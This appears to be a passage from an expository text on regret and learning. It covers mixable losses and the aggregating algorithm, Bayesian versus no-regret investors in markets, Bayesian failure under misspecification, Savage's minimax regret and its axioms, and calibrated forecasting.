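Exponential weights can also resemble Bayesian updating when the loss isn't logarithmic. For squared loss, exp(−η × loss) has the shape of a normal density, so the weights are posterior probabilities in a model with normally distributed errors. But the Bayesian forecast is a mixture of normal densities, while the learner must predict a single number. Foster and Rakhlin explain that the regret bound for logarithmic loss therefore does not carry over directly.

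The proof for logarithmic loss needs only one property of the mixture: in every round, its loss equals −ln Σ v(i) exp(−ℓ(i)), where v(i) is the current weight of expert i and ℓ(i) its loss in that round. For another loss and another learning rate η, the corresponding quantity is

mix loss = −(1/η) ln Σ v(i) exp(−η ℓ(i)).

The mix loss depends on the outcome. If in every round the learner can find a forecast whose loss is no greater than the mix loss for every outcome, the same cancellation bounds its regret against expert i by ln(1/w(i))/η. A loss is η-mixable if such a forecast exists for all weights and expert forecasts. Vovk's aggregating algorithm, which Reid, Frongillo and Williamson (2014) describe in *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating*, uses this property.

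1. Start: give the experts prior weights that add to 1.
2. Combine: collect the experts' forecasts and work out the mix loss for every possible outcome.
3. Predict: announce a forecast whose loss is at most the mix loss, whichever outcome appears.
4. Reweight: multiply each expert's weight by exp(−η × its loss), rescale the weights to add to 1, and return to step 2.

For logarithmic loss with η = 1, the Bayesian mixture meets the condition in step 3 with equality, so the algorithm reduces to Bayes' rule. Reid and colleagues also describe step 4 as a compromise in which the new weights minimize the experts' average loss plus 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old weights. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. From the prior to certainty about expert i, it equals ln(1/w(i)), so the regret bound measures how far the learner's prior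 was from certainty about the best expert. *Generalized Mixability via Entropic Duality* (Reid, Williamson and colleagues, 2015) replaces this divergence with others and still obtains constant regret for losses that satisfy a matching condition, so constant regret does not require exponential weights.

Squared loss is mixable. When forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the learning rate η can be as high as 2, which gives a regret of at most (1/2) ln N. For ten experts this is 1.15, compared with 4.6 for the simple weighted average of their forecasts. The improvement comes from step 3. Suppose one expert, with weight 0.8, forecasts rain with probability 1, and the other, with weight 0.2, forecasts it with probability 0. With η = 2, the mix loss is 0.095 if it rains and 0.588 if it doesn't. The weighted average forecast, 0.8, would lose 0.64 on a dry day, which is more than the mix loss.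 A forecast of 0.75 loses 0.0625 if it rains and 0.5625 if it doesn't, both less than the mix loss. *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (Vovk and Zhdanov, 2007) extends the method to squared loss with more than two outcomes and applies it to football and tennis matches.

*Online Learning* proves that absolute loss, the distance between forecast and outcome, isn't mixable. Two experts with equal weights, one forecasting 0 and the other 1, are enough to show this. Whatever the learner forecasts, it loses at least 1/2 on one of the two outcomes. The mix loss is the same for both outcomes and is below 1/2 for every positive learning rate η. It is 0.283 for η = 2, 0.380 for η = 1, and 0.4875 for η = 0.1. At η = 0.1, the gap between 1/2 and the mix loss is 0.0125, or η/8, the same amount per round that Hoeffding's lemma added to the bound for Hedge. As with Hedge, the best choice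 of η therefore gives regret of order √T.

No method can bring this down to a constant. If a fair coin determines the outcomes, every forecast between 0 and 1 has an expected absolute loss of 1/2, so the earlier lower limit of about 0.4√T applies. The umbrella problem also has absolute loss, because a learner that carries an umbrella with probability q has an expected loss equal to the distance between q and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and dry weather as 0. More generally, *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) states that if a loss is not η-mixable, no strategy can guarantee a regret of at most (ln N)/η.

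Low logarithmic regret also doesn't make it safe to act on the posterior when the decision has a different loss. Suppose it rains on 60 per cent of days. Model A always gives rain probability 0.6, while model B gives either 0.99 or 0.01 and favours the correct outcome on 80 per cent of days. Logarithmic loss penalises B's confident mistakes heavily, so B's loss averages 0.93 per day, compared with 0.67 for A. After 100 days, the odds in favour of A are over a hundred billion to one. A Bayesian who carries an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not will then carry one every day and be wrong 40 per cent of the time. Following B would halve the mistakes, and exponential weighting would come to favour B if the weights depended on the umbrella losses instead.

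## Bayesian and no-regret learners when the prior is right and when it is wrong

A coherent forecaster is in effect running exponential weights, but the quality of its forecasts depends on its models and prior, which the axioms leave almost entirely open. An investment market is one way to measure the effects of these choices, because investors who forecast badly lose money to those who forecast well. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) put Bayesian and no-regret learners into the same market and asked which keep their wealth.

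### How the market turns regret into wealth

In each round, one of finitely many states occurs, drawn independently with fixed probabilities q. Each state has its own asset, which pays out only in that state. Investors divide all their wealth among the assets, and those who hold the winning asset share the whole pool in proportion to how much they put into that asset. Real assets pay out in many states, but the results carry over if investors can combine them, with short sales where necessary, into bets on single states.

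Suppose there are two states, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and two investors who each own half the wealth. One splits her money 70:30 between an asset that pays in state 1 and an asset that pays in state 2. The other splits his 80:20, so 0.75 of the pool is on state 1 and 0.25 is on state 2. If state 1 occurs, the 70:30 investor ends with 0.35/0.75 = 0.467 of the wealth. If state 2 occurs, she ends with 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. The ratio of her wealth to his is multiplied by 0.7/0.8 in state 1 and by 0.3/0.2 in state 2, because the prices cancel out. The logarithm of this ratio rises by 0.028 per round on average, so after 100 rounds she is typically about 17 times as rich as he is.

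An investor's logarithmic loss in a round depends on the share of wealth that he put on the state that occurred, and the experts are all the fixed splits. For any two investors A and B,

ln(wealth of A / wealth of B) = regret of B − regret of A + ln(initial wealth of A / initial wealth of B).

This equation holds after every round, whatever methods the investors use. Easley and colleagues define survival as keeping a share of total wealth above some positive level in the long run. An investor therefore survives only if his regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a constant. If the gap grows without limit, his share tends to zero. This happens even when his regret grows as 2 ln T and a competitor's grows as ln T.

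### When the prior includes the truth

Even an investor who knows q has some regret, because the best split in hindsight matches the observed frequencies, which differ from q by chance. With S states, her expected regret approaches (S − 1)/2, or 0.5 for two states. A Bayesian who wants to maximize the expected growth of his wealth splits it according to his current probabilities. If his prior covers finitely many models, including q, the mixture bound implies that his regret exceeds hers by at most the logarithm of 1 over q's prior weight. His expected regret therefore stays below a constant, and he drives out every learner whose regret keeps growing.

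Such learners include good ones, such as methods that compete with every possible split without using a list of models and can guarantee regret of order ln T. A Bayesian with a smooth prior over all possible probabilities also has regret of this order, and he too vanishes when he competes with a Bayesian whose finite list includes q. The weight that the prior gives to the truth decides the outcome.

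The table gives each investor's expected shortfall in log wealth relative to someone who knows that state 1 has probability 0.7.

| Bayesian's prior for the probability of state 1 | 100 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 | at most 1.1 | at most 1.1 | at most 1.1 |
| Uniform over all values from 0 to 1 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Equal weights on 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 | 3.9 | 283 | about 28,000 |

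After a million rounds, the investor with the uniform prior has a shortfall of 0.0000063 per round, which is excellent by the no-regret standard. But if he and the investor in the first row started with equal wealth, he typically has less than 1 per cent as much as that investor. Vanishing average regret therefore does not guarantee survival against a better-informed rival.

Easley and colleagues also simulated this market, with the same probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Their no-regret learner used UCB (upper confidence bound), a bandit algorithm that in each round adopts the model with the most optimistic performance estimate. When a Bayesian and a UCB learner both considered 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the Bayesian drove the UCB learner out of the market. In another simulation, two Bayesians started with equal wealth and uniform priors, one over those three models and the other over the same three plus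 0.5. Both survived, but the one with the shorter list stayed wealthier. Their regrets relative to the true model tend to ln 3 and ln 4, so their wealth should settle at a ratio of 4 to 3. When two UCB learners used the same two lists, the shorter list helped only at the start.

These results depend on wealth compounding and on investors caring about its growth rate. An investor who instead maximizes expected wealth is equally coherent, but even if he knows q, he puts everything on the asset with the best odds and loses it all the first time another state occurs. In the 0.7 market, he has less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting ten rounds. Economists have long disputed whether growth is the right objective. Easley and colleagues also note that where gains add up rather than compound, as in many models of auctions and online pricing, a slow learner can keep earning money without facing extinction.

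### When the prior excludes the truth

If no model on the Bayesian's list is correct, his posterior converges to the one closest to q in Kullback–Leibler divergence. His regret then grows in proportion to T, and any learner with no regret against all fixed splits drives him out of the market. For the investor in the last row of the table, the closest model is 0.8. Averaging 0.8 and 0.3 with fixed weights of 80% and 20% would match q exactly, but his posterior puts nearly all its weight on 0.8.

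Easley and colleagues ran this investor against a UCB learner for a million rounds, starting from equal wealth. The UCB learner chose among 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. In the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held half the wealth about half the time, because he had settled on a nearly correct model while the UCB learner was still experimenting. In the last 500,000 rounds, the UCB learner held almost all the wealth almost all the time. The simulation favours the UCB learner because its list includes the true value. The theorem does not depend on this advantage, because its learners compete with every split and need no list.

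A Bayesian whose closest model is slightly wrong can stay ahead of a no-regret learner for a long time. Suppose that in a market with two states, the true probability differs from that of his closest model by ε. He can expect to hold more than half the wealth for a time of order 1/ε² against a rival with constant regret, at most of order 1/ε³ if the rival's regret grows as ln T, and of order 1/ε⁴ if it grows as √T. An error ten times smaller could therefore keep him ahead of a √T learner for 10,000 times as long.

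### Noisy updates and changing markets

A Bayesian whose prior includes the truth can still fail to learn it if he makes small mistakes in applying Bayes' rule. Easley and colleagues consider a learner who compares the true model with one false model. In each round, he multiplies his current log odds by 1 − η and the new evidence by 1 + η, or the other way round, with equal probability. Although these errors average to zero, old evidence gradually loses weight, because multiplying by 1.01 and then by 0.99 gives 0.9999. Evidence typically loses half its weight after about 14,000 rounds with η = 0.01, and after about 140 with η = 0.1. His log odds never settle, his regret grows in proportion to T, and any learner that converges to the truth drives him out of the market. The harm comes from misweighting the accumulated evidence, since if he misweighted only the new evidence in each round, his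 log odds would still grow at the same average rate as without errors and he would converge.

A Bayesian who updates perfectly can also do badly when the market changes. Suppose he considers only two models, which give state 1 probability 3/4 and 1/4. The first is true for 600 rounds and the second for the next 300. By round 600, the odds in favour of the first model are about 10^143 to one, and it would take about 600 rounds of the second model to cancel them. He therefore bets on the wrong model throughout the last 300 rounds, and his log wealth falls by about 165 relative to that of an investor who knows about the change.

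Easley and colleagues propose two repairs.

- A floor on the weights: after the update in round t, the learner adds 1/t² to every model's weight and rescales. In the example, the second model then has a weight of about 1/360,000 after 600 rounds, and it catches up in roughly 23 rounds. Regret stays constant if nothing changes and is logarithmic in T after a change from one model on the list to another.
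- A switch: the learner follows the Bayesian strategy but simulates a no-regret learner alongside it. If the Bayesian's losses exceed the simulated learner's by a threshold that grows slightly faster than √t, he switches to the no-regret strategy for good. If the prior includes the truth, he switches by mistake with probability at most 1/T and his expected regret stays constant. If it doesn't, his regret is at most the no-regret learner's plus the threshold and a constant.

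### When Bayes' rule misses the best available model

In a stable market, a Bayesian whose models are all wrong still settles on the best of them. Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, constructed a problem in which he fails to settle on the best model, however much data he sees. The task is to predict a yes-or-no label from a list of features, using an infinite set of prediction rules called classifiers. Bayes' rule needs probabilities, so they give each classifier an unknown error rate and assume that it errs at this rate on every example, whatever the features are.

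In one version of their example, a good classifier errs on 20 per cent of examples and infinitely many bad ones err on 30 per cent. The bad classifiers are always right on the easy 40 per cent of examples and guess independently on the rest. After 1,000 examples, about 600 of them hard, any particular bad classifier has guessed every label correctly with probability 2^−600. But among the first 2^600 or so, one has probably done it. Suppose the prior weight of the k-th bad classifier is roughly proportional to 1/k, as in some standard priors over whole numbers. The lucky classifier then has a prior weight of about 2^−600 and a perfect record. The good classifier has made about 200 errors, so its model gives the observed labels a probability of only about 2^−722. The posterior therefore gives the lucky classifier far more weight, although it will err on 30 per cent of new examples. As more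 data arrive, it starts making errors, and another lucky classifier from further down the list replaces it.

With other settings, a learner who adopts the most probable classifier can err on nearly 36 per cent of examples when the best classifier errs on 20 per cent. Grünwald and Langford prove that a learner who averages over the whole posterior can err on up to nearly 26 per cent here, and they suspect that the true limit is also 36 per cent. The mixture bound still holds, but it is weak. Each mistake adds at least one bit to the Bayesian's logarithmic loss, so the bound allows an error rate of about 8 per cent when the best classifier errs on 1 per cent of examples, and 72 per cent, which is worse than tossing a coin, when the best classifier errs on 20 per cent.

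Grünwald and Langford also show that the Bayesian can fail even when the prior over classifiers is correct. They draw the problem at random so that each classifier is the best one with exactly its prior probability, and the Bayesian still fails with probability 1. This happens because the models falsely assume that a classifier's errors are independent of the features. If one of the models were exactly true and had positive prior weight, the posterior would concentrate on it.

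Grünwald and Langford argue that people routinely use Bayes' rule when every model is wrong, because they rarely know how errors depend on the features. This is their reply to Bayesians who might object that the rule was never meant for such cases. They concede that Bayesians have seldom applied this conversion to classifiers with yes-or-no outputs. With decision trees, statisticians usually allow a different error rate in each leaf, which avoids the problem but requires a much larger set of models. The permanent failure also requires a very rich set of classifiers. With a finite set, the posterior eventually concentrates on the best classifier, though with 2^600 classifiers it can be misleading for hundreds of examples.

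The data and the prior contain enough information to find the good classifier. A rule known as the Occam's razor bound picks the classifier with the lowest sum of its observed error rate and

√((ln(1/prior weight) + ln m) / 2m),

where m is the number of examples. After 1,000 examples, this sum is about 0.46 for the lucky classifier. For the good classifier it is about 0.26, if its prior weight is 1/2. Grünwald and Langford prove that the rule's error rate approaches the best available on every such problem. A coherent person who uses Bayes' rule has no such guarantee, so coherence alone does not ensure that he learns well from evidence.

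### A learning rate below 1

Another remedy keeps the posterior but reduces the influence of the data. The learner raises each likelihood to a power η below 1 before multiplying it by the prior weight, which amounts to running exponential weights under logarithmic loss with learning rate η. In the example above, η = 1/2 changes the good classifier's factor from 2^−722 to 2^−361, while the lucky classifier's stays at 2^−600. Bad classifiers that were only partly lucky get more weight than the lucky one, but their combined weight is only about 2^−410, so the good classifier gets most of the posterior weight.

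*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) calls the original example quite artificial, but reports that Grünwald and van Ommen found the same failure in ordinary linear regression in 2017. They also showed that the minimum description length method, a close relative of Bayesian model choice, eventually selects the best of finitely many submodels but may select arbitrarily bad ones even in fairly large samples. Their Safe Bayesian algorithm learns η from the data, which standard Bayesian methods cannot do.

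A lower learning rate does little harm when the prior is right. The bound on regret against a model rises from ln(1/w) to ln(1/w)/η, where w is the model's prior weight, so an investor whose finite list of models includes the true one still survives. A lower rate doesn't help the investor who considers only 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, because his posterior still converges to 0.8, just more slowly.

Updating with the likelihood raised to a power η below 1 also gives up some of the consistency over time that coherence was meant to secure. Suppose a person starts with even odds between two models and then sees evidence that is 100 times likelier under one of them. His prior gave that model a conditional probability of 0.99 on this evidence, but with η = 1/2 he gives it only 0.91 after seeing the evidence. If he planned in advance to accept a bet on the model at odds that require a probability of at least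 0.95, he will now refuse it.

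## Savage's minimax regret and the regret of online learning

Savage proposed a different use of regret in 1951, six years before Hannan's study of repeated games. His rule, minimax regret, is for a single decision made without probabilities. It compares each act with the best act available in each state. Online regret compares a whole run of choices with the best single expert, which may do much worse than the best possible run. Whether a learner can meet the standard depends on which benchmark is used.

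### Minimax regret in a single decision

To apply Savage's rule, a person finds the best payoff in each state and works out how far each act falls short of it. The person then picks the act whose largest shortfall is smallest. Each cell in the table gives the values for states 1 and 2, in that order.

| Act | Payoffs | Regrets when only a and b are available | Regrets when c is also available |
|---|---|---|---|
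| a | 10, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 12 |
| b | 5, 4 | 5, 0 | 5, 8 |
| c | 0, 12 | | 10, 0 |

If only a and b are available, minimax regret picks a, whose largest regret is 4, over b, whose largest regret is 5. Maximin, a more cautious rule, picks the act with the highest worst payoff. It picks b, because b's worst payoff is 4 and a's is 0.

Savage defended minimax regret with an example from the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann. A person sees n tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is unknown, announces a number between 0 and 1 as a forecast of the next toss (1 for heads, 0 for tails), and pays a fine equal to the squared error. To minimize the largest expected fine, the person must announce 1/2 regardless of the tosses, which Savage considered absurd. He subtracted the fine that someone who knew the probability of heads would expect to pay. The remainder, the regret, is the squared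 distance between the announcement and that probability. A person who minimizes the largest expected regret uses the tosses, and announces 0.68 after 70 heads in 100. With 100 tosses, the largest expected regret is 0.002, compared with 0.25 for someone who always announces 1/2.

### How an extra option changes the choice

When c becomes available, the rule switches from a to b, because b's largest regret, 8, is now the smallest of the three. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected that the choice changes even though the person doesn't choose c and the payoffs of a and b stay the same. Savage compared the switch to telling a butcher that, since he has geese, you'll take a duck instead of a chicken.

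If the person compares only two acts at a time, the rule prefers a to b, c to a and c to b. Yet it chooses b when all three are available. Using only pairwise comparisons doesn't solve the problem, because the preferences can form a cycle. For example, if three acts pay (0, 1, 3), (3, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 0) in three states, the rule prefers the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

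Once c is available, b is also dominated. Taking a with probability 0.55 and c with probability 0.45 has expected payoffs of 5.5 and 5.4 in the two states, both higher than b's. Under Savage's own version of the rule, which allows such mixtures, one would take a with probability 5/11 and c with probability 6/11, for a largest expected regret of 5.45.

Mixtures prevent dominated choices, but the choice can still depend on an option that nobody takes. The following payoffs produce the butcher's case.

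| Act | Payoffs | Regrets without goose | Regrets with goose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 6, 20 | 0, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Chicken | 4, 24 | 2, 2 | 8, 2 |
| Ham | 0, 26 | 6, 0 | 12, 0 |
| Goose | 12, 0 | | 0, 26 |

Without goose, each act's two regrets add up to at least 4, so no mixture of acts can bring both below 2, and the rule picks chicken. With goose, 2.5 times the first regret plus the second is at least 21 for every act, so no mixture can bring both below 6, and the rule picks duck.

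Savage agreed that it would be absurd to call the act chosen by minimax regret the best one, but said that nobody claims this. He defended minimax regret as a rule of thumb for cases where a person's probabilities are too vague to use. A consistent idea of "best" requires a single ranking of acts, and if that ranking also obeys the sure-thing principle, it practically defines the person's probabilities.

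Savage had another reason to regard the minimax rule as a rule of thumb. Suppose a person estimates a coin's bias from 100,000 tosses and wants a small squared error. The minimax estimate has an expected error about 0.6 per cent lower than the observed frequency of heads if the coin is fair, but about 55 per cent higher if the bias is 0.8. Savage thought that most people would use the frequency, because they wouldn't give enough probability to biases very close to 1/2.

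Menu dependence makes sense when the rule settles disagreements within a group. Savage imagined a banquet committee that is about to buy chicken, learns that goose is also available, and compromises on duck. In the table above, the two states can stand for two members with different tastes. Once goose is available, chicken gives the first member a regret of 8 and the second a regret of 2, while duck gives each of them a regret of 6. If the committee wants to limit the largest regret of any member, it has a good reason to switch to duck, but that reason doesn't apply to someone who cares only about their own payoffs. An extra option can sometimes provide information about the state, but a coherent agent would respond to that information too.

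The dependence is also limited, because an option that doesn't beat all the others in any state leaves the benchmark, and therefore all the regrets, unchanged. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) gives the example of someone with a $10 bill who can buy one $10 lottery ticket or two $5 tickets. Adding the option of burning the bill makes no difference under minimax regret. People's choices, however, can depend on such options. In an experiment the paper describes, 36 per cent of people offered either $6 or a good pen took the pen. When another group was also offered a second, inferior pen, 46 per cent took the good one.

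### Which conditions a rule can satisfy

Chernoff and John Milnor both published axiomatic studies of decisions without probabilities in 1954. Milnor's began as a RAND Corporation memorandum, *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951). Three of the conditions in this literature explain most of the differences between the rules. The last column is for the rule that treats all states as equally likely.

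| Condition | Maximin | Minimax regret | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option never changes the ranking of the others | yes | only if the new option doesn't beat all the others in any state | yes |
| Adding the same amount to every act's payoff in one state changes nothing | no | yes | yes |
| Splitting a state into two with identical payoffs changes nothing | yes | yes | no |

Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, states a theorem of Milnor's that the first two conditions, together with two modest requirements, allow only equal weights on the states. The requirements are that an act that is better in every state ranks higher, and that the labels of acts and states don't matter.

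To see why, take two acts that pay (6, 0) and (2, 4). Since labels don't matter, (6, 0) is as good as (0, 6). Subtracting 4 from every payoff in state 2 turns (0, 6) and (2, 4) into (0, 2) and (2, 0), which are equally good for the same reason. So (6, 0) and (2, 4), whose payoffs have the same sum, are equally good. The first condition is necessary because the argument brings in an extra act, (0, 6). Maskin also credits Chernoff with a theorem that derives equal weights from a slightly weaker condition on menus and some further axioms.

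Equal weights make the choice depend on how finely the person describes the states. The totals for a and b are 10 and 9, so the rule picks a. If the person splits state 2 into two states with the same payoffs, the totals become 10 and 13, and the rule picks b. According to Maskin, the condition that forbids this dependence captures complete ignorance better than any other condition. A person with Savage's probabilities avoids the problem by dividing the probability of state 2 between its parts, but then the labels of the states matter.

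In *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, Puppe and Schlag (2006) give a set of axioms that only minimax regret satisfies. They weaken the first condition to the form in the table, replace the second with an independence axiom from Chernoff, and keep the third. The independence axiom requires that the ranking of the acts stay the same however likely it is that a chance event will cancel the person's choice and substitute a payoff that depends only on the state.

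Under Chernoff's axiom, the payoffs can be adjusted until the best payoff is the same in every state. For a and b, adding 6 to all payoffs in state 2 does this, giving (10, 6) and (5, 10). Regret is now 10 minus the payoff, so minimax regret and maximin lead to the same choice, and Milnor's proof for maximin completes the argument. The result also requires that the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. If a firm's payoffs are always higher in a boom than in a recession, the axioms also permit a rule that ignores one of the two states.

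Puppe and Schlag suggest reading independence as consistency over time, because it shouldn't matter whether the person chooses before or after finding out about the chance event. Stoye (2011) likewise finds that independence is the axiom that selects minimax regret over maximin. His decision maker knows the probabilities under each of several models but has none for the models themselves. Within any one menu, minimax regret also satisfies completeness and transitivity. It therefore keeps some of the consistency over time that coherence was meant to secure but gives up consistency across menus, while maximin does the reverse.

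### A long game as one decision

Savage's rule can also cover a game of T rounds if the person treats the whole game as one decision. An act is then a plan for what to do in every round after every possible past, and a state is a complete sequence of outcomes. Suppose the person guesses coin tosses, and each mistake adds 1 to the loss. For every sequence, some plan guesses all the tosses correctly, so a plan's regret in each state is its expected number of mistakes.

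Averaged over all sequences, every plan makes T/2 mistakes, so its largest regret is at least T/2. A plan achieves this minimum only if it makes exactly T/2 expected mistakes on every sequence. The last guess must be a fair coin toss whatever the earlier outcomes were, since otherwise one of the two final outcomes would produce more expected mistakes. The same argument applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first. Under Savage's rule, the person must therefore toss a fair coin in every round, even after 999 heads in a row.

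Online learning keeps the rest of the calculation but uses an easier benchmark, the better of "always heads" and "always tails". The unavoidable regret is then about 0.4√T (more exactly, √(T/(2π))), which is the expected regret of any forecaster on fair coin flips. Cover's method achieves this minimum. At T = 10,000, the regret is about 40 instead of 5,000, or 0.004 per round instead of 0.5.

A two-round example shows the effect of the benchmark. The table gives the expected number of mistakes for two plans and for the better constant guess.

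| Sequence | Better constant guess | Toss a fair coin twice | Toss a fair coin, then repeat the first outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| heads, tails | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| tails, heads | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| tails, tails | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Measured against a perfect guesser, the plan that ignores the first outcome has a largest regret of 1 and the plan that learns from it has a largest regret of 1.5, so Savage's rule selects the first plan. Measured against the better constant guess, their largest regrets are 1 and 0.5, so the second plan is preferable.

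Savage's treatment of the coin with the fine depended on a similar choice. He used the coin's bias as the state, so his benchmark was someone who knew the bias but not the next toss. If the state had included the next toss, the benchmark would have paid no fine, and a person following the rule would again have announced 1/2.

The benchmark in online learning is attainable because it is less demanding. If heads and tails alternate, a learner can be wrong half the time and have no regret. Online regret can also be negative, unlike Savage's. The no-regret standard doesn't single out one plan. Exponential weights and Cover's method both meet it, though after 10,000 rounds the first guarantees a regret of at most 59 and the second at most 40.

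### When someone adds an expert

Chernoff's problem also arises in online learning, because regret is measured against a benchmark that depends on the set of experts. Suppose the two-round game gains a third expert that guesses heads and then tails. The benchmark for that sequence falls from 1 mistake to 0. The plan that repeats the first outcome now has a largest regret of 1.5, while tossing a fair coin twice still has a largest regret of 1, so the ranking of the two plans reverses. The new expert changes the benchmark but gives the learner no new options, since the learner could already guess heads and then tails.

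Adding an expert also affects the learner's weights. With a fixed learning rate, exponential weights keeps the ratio between any two experts' weights the same when other experts are added. But several experts can recommend the same action, so adding experts can change the ranking of actions. In the umbrella problem, suppose "always" has weight 1 and "never" has weight 0.5, so the learner carries an umbrella with probability 0.67. Adding two more copies of "never", each with weight 0.5, lowers the probability to 0.4.

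The copies of "never" do no better than the original, so they don't change the benchmark. They wouldn't affect minimax regret either, so exponential weights is more sensitive to redundant additions than Savage's rule. Dividing the original prior weight of "never" among its copies fixes this. Under logarithmic loss, adding an expert is equivalent to changing the prior. A coherent person with a different prior may well choose differently from the same menu, so the resulting change in choices isn't inconsistency across menus in Savage's sense.

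An unnecessary expert does limited harm over many rounds. Going from two experts to three raises the regret bound after 10,000 rounds from 59 to 74, so the learner's expected loss exceeds that of the better original expert by at most 74, or 0.0074 per round. In Savage's single decision, switching from a to b because of c raises the loss by 5 out of 10 if state 1 occurs, and there are no later rounds to make up for it.

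### Weighted regret

Savage's original rule ignores evidence that makes some states more plausible than others. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, modify the rule to take such evidence into account. In their example, a robot falls down a flight of stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. If the stairs are ten feet high, one cupcake breaks, which the client will accept. If they are fifteen feet high, ten break, which the client won't accept. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or open the container and check.

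| Act | Payoffs with one and ten broken | Regrets | Weighted regrets after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000, −10,000 | 0, 10,000 | 0, 3,855 |
| Go back | 0, 0 | 10,000, 0 | 10,000, 0 |
| Check | 5,001, −4,999 | 4,999, 4,999 | 4,999, 1,927 |

The robot minimizes its maximum regret by checking. Suppose a passer-by then truthfully reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This report is more likely if one cupcake is broken than if ten are, but the usual way of updating a set of probability distributions doesn't reflect the difference because it applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. The first distribution still gives probability 1 to one broken cupcake and the second still gives probability 1 to ten, so the regrets stay the same. They would stay the same even if the passer-by had reported 990 intact cupcakes.

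Halpern and Leung give each distribution a weight, multiply it by the probability that the distribution gave to the evidence, and rescale so that the largest weight is 1. The report has probability 0.90 if one cupcake is broken and 0.35 if ten are, so the weights become 1 and 0.39. The robot then multiplies each expected regret by the weight of its distribution and picks the act whose largest weighted regret is smallest, which in the example is now to continue. The rule reduces to Savage's minimax regret if all the weights are equal and the set contains every possible distribution, and to maximizing expected utility if the set contains only one.

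The weights change just as they do in exponential weights under logarithmic loss with a learning rate of 1. But here they scale the regrets instead of being used to average forecasts, so they needn't add up to 1. A person can start with a weight of 1 on each of infinitely many hypotheses, which no probability distribution allows.

If the observations come from a stable source, such as repeated tosses of one coin, the weights of all but the distributions closest to that source almost surely tend to zero. When only one remains, the person ends up maximizing expected utility with it. Halpern and Leung warn against this way of updating when the source changes, as when each toss uses a coin with a different bias. The regret bound for exponential weights does not require a stable source. Weighted regret still depends on the menu, because its benchmark in each state is the best available act.

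## Calibrated forecasting of an arbitrary sequence

Calibration, unlike regret, needs no benchmark, because it compares a forecaster's announcements only with the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain on each of T days. For each probability p that she uses, let n(p) be the number of days on which she announced it and r(p) the fraction of those days on which it rained. Then

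calibration error = Σ (n(p)/T) × |r(p) − p|,

where the sum runs over all the probabilities she used. If she announced 0.2 on 60 days, of which 15 were wet, and 0.7 on 40 days, of which 26 were wet, the frequencies are 0.25 and 0.65. Each is off by 0.05, so her calibration error is 0.05.

The definition is useless if the forecaster never repeats a forecast, because each observed frequency r(p) is then 0 or 1. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) therefore restricts her to a finite list of forecasts, such as the multiples of 0.1. A method is ε-calibrated if its expected calibration error in the long run is at most ε on every sequence.

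### What a coherent forecaster expects of herself

The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster must expect to be calibrated. Suppose that each day she announces her probability of rain given everything that has happened so far. If she announces a probability close to p on infinitely many days, she is certain in advance that the fraction of those days that are wet will end up close to p.

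The reason is a law of large numbers. *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction* (Vovk, 2006) states that if each forecast is the true probability of rain given the past, the average difference between outcomes and forecasts tends to zero with probability 1. The days need not be independent. The forecaster believes her forecasts are the true probabilities, so she expects the law to apply to them. If she announces 0.7 on 1,000 days, she is about 95 per cent sure that between 67 and 73 per cent of them will be wet. With 10,000 such days, the range narrows to between 69 and 71 per cent.

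This certainty, like that of Savage's person about the coin, is only as good as the forecaster's prior. A coherent forecaster also gives probability zero to staying badly calibrated for ever, although bad calibration is common in practice. Foster and Vohra cite a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock of pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave probabilities of 65 per cent to favourable scenarios that happened 15 per cent of the time, and pessimists gave 70 per cent to bleak ones that happened 12 per cent of the time.

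### A sequence that defeats every deterministic forecaster

In 1985, Dawid and another statistician, David Oakes, showed that no deterministic method is calibrated on every sequence. Suppose it rains exactly on those days when the forecast is below 1/2. A forecaster who always announces 0.4 then sees rain every day. In general, the frequency of rain is 1 on days with a forecast below 1/2 and 0 on all other days, so every forecast differs from the corresponding frequency by at least 1/2. *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) traces the argument back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963.

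Vovk notes that the sequence looks easy to predict, since anyone who can compute the forecast can compute the weather. The forecaster cannot use this, because the weather changes whenever she changes her forecast.

The example covers every coherent forecaster, because her prior and the past weather determine her forecasts. It does not contradict Dawid's theorem. Each day's weather is an outcome to which she gave a probability of at most 1/2, so she gives the first 20 days a probability of at most one in a million and the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. Her certainty that she will be calibrated is therefore coherent, even though it is mistaken on this sequence.

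### Randomizing between neighbouring forecasts

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomizes can make her expected calibration error as small as she likes, whatever the weather. As with exponential weights, this requires the opponent to choose each day's weather before seeing the result of her draw. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that many journals rejected the paper on the grounds that it "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report.

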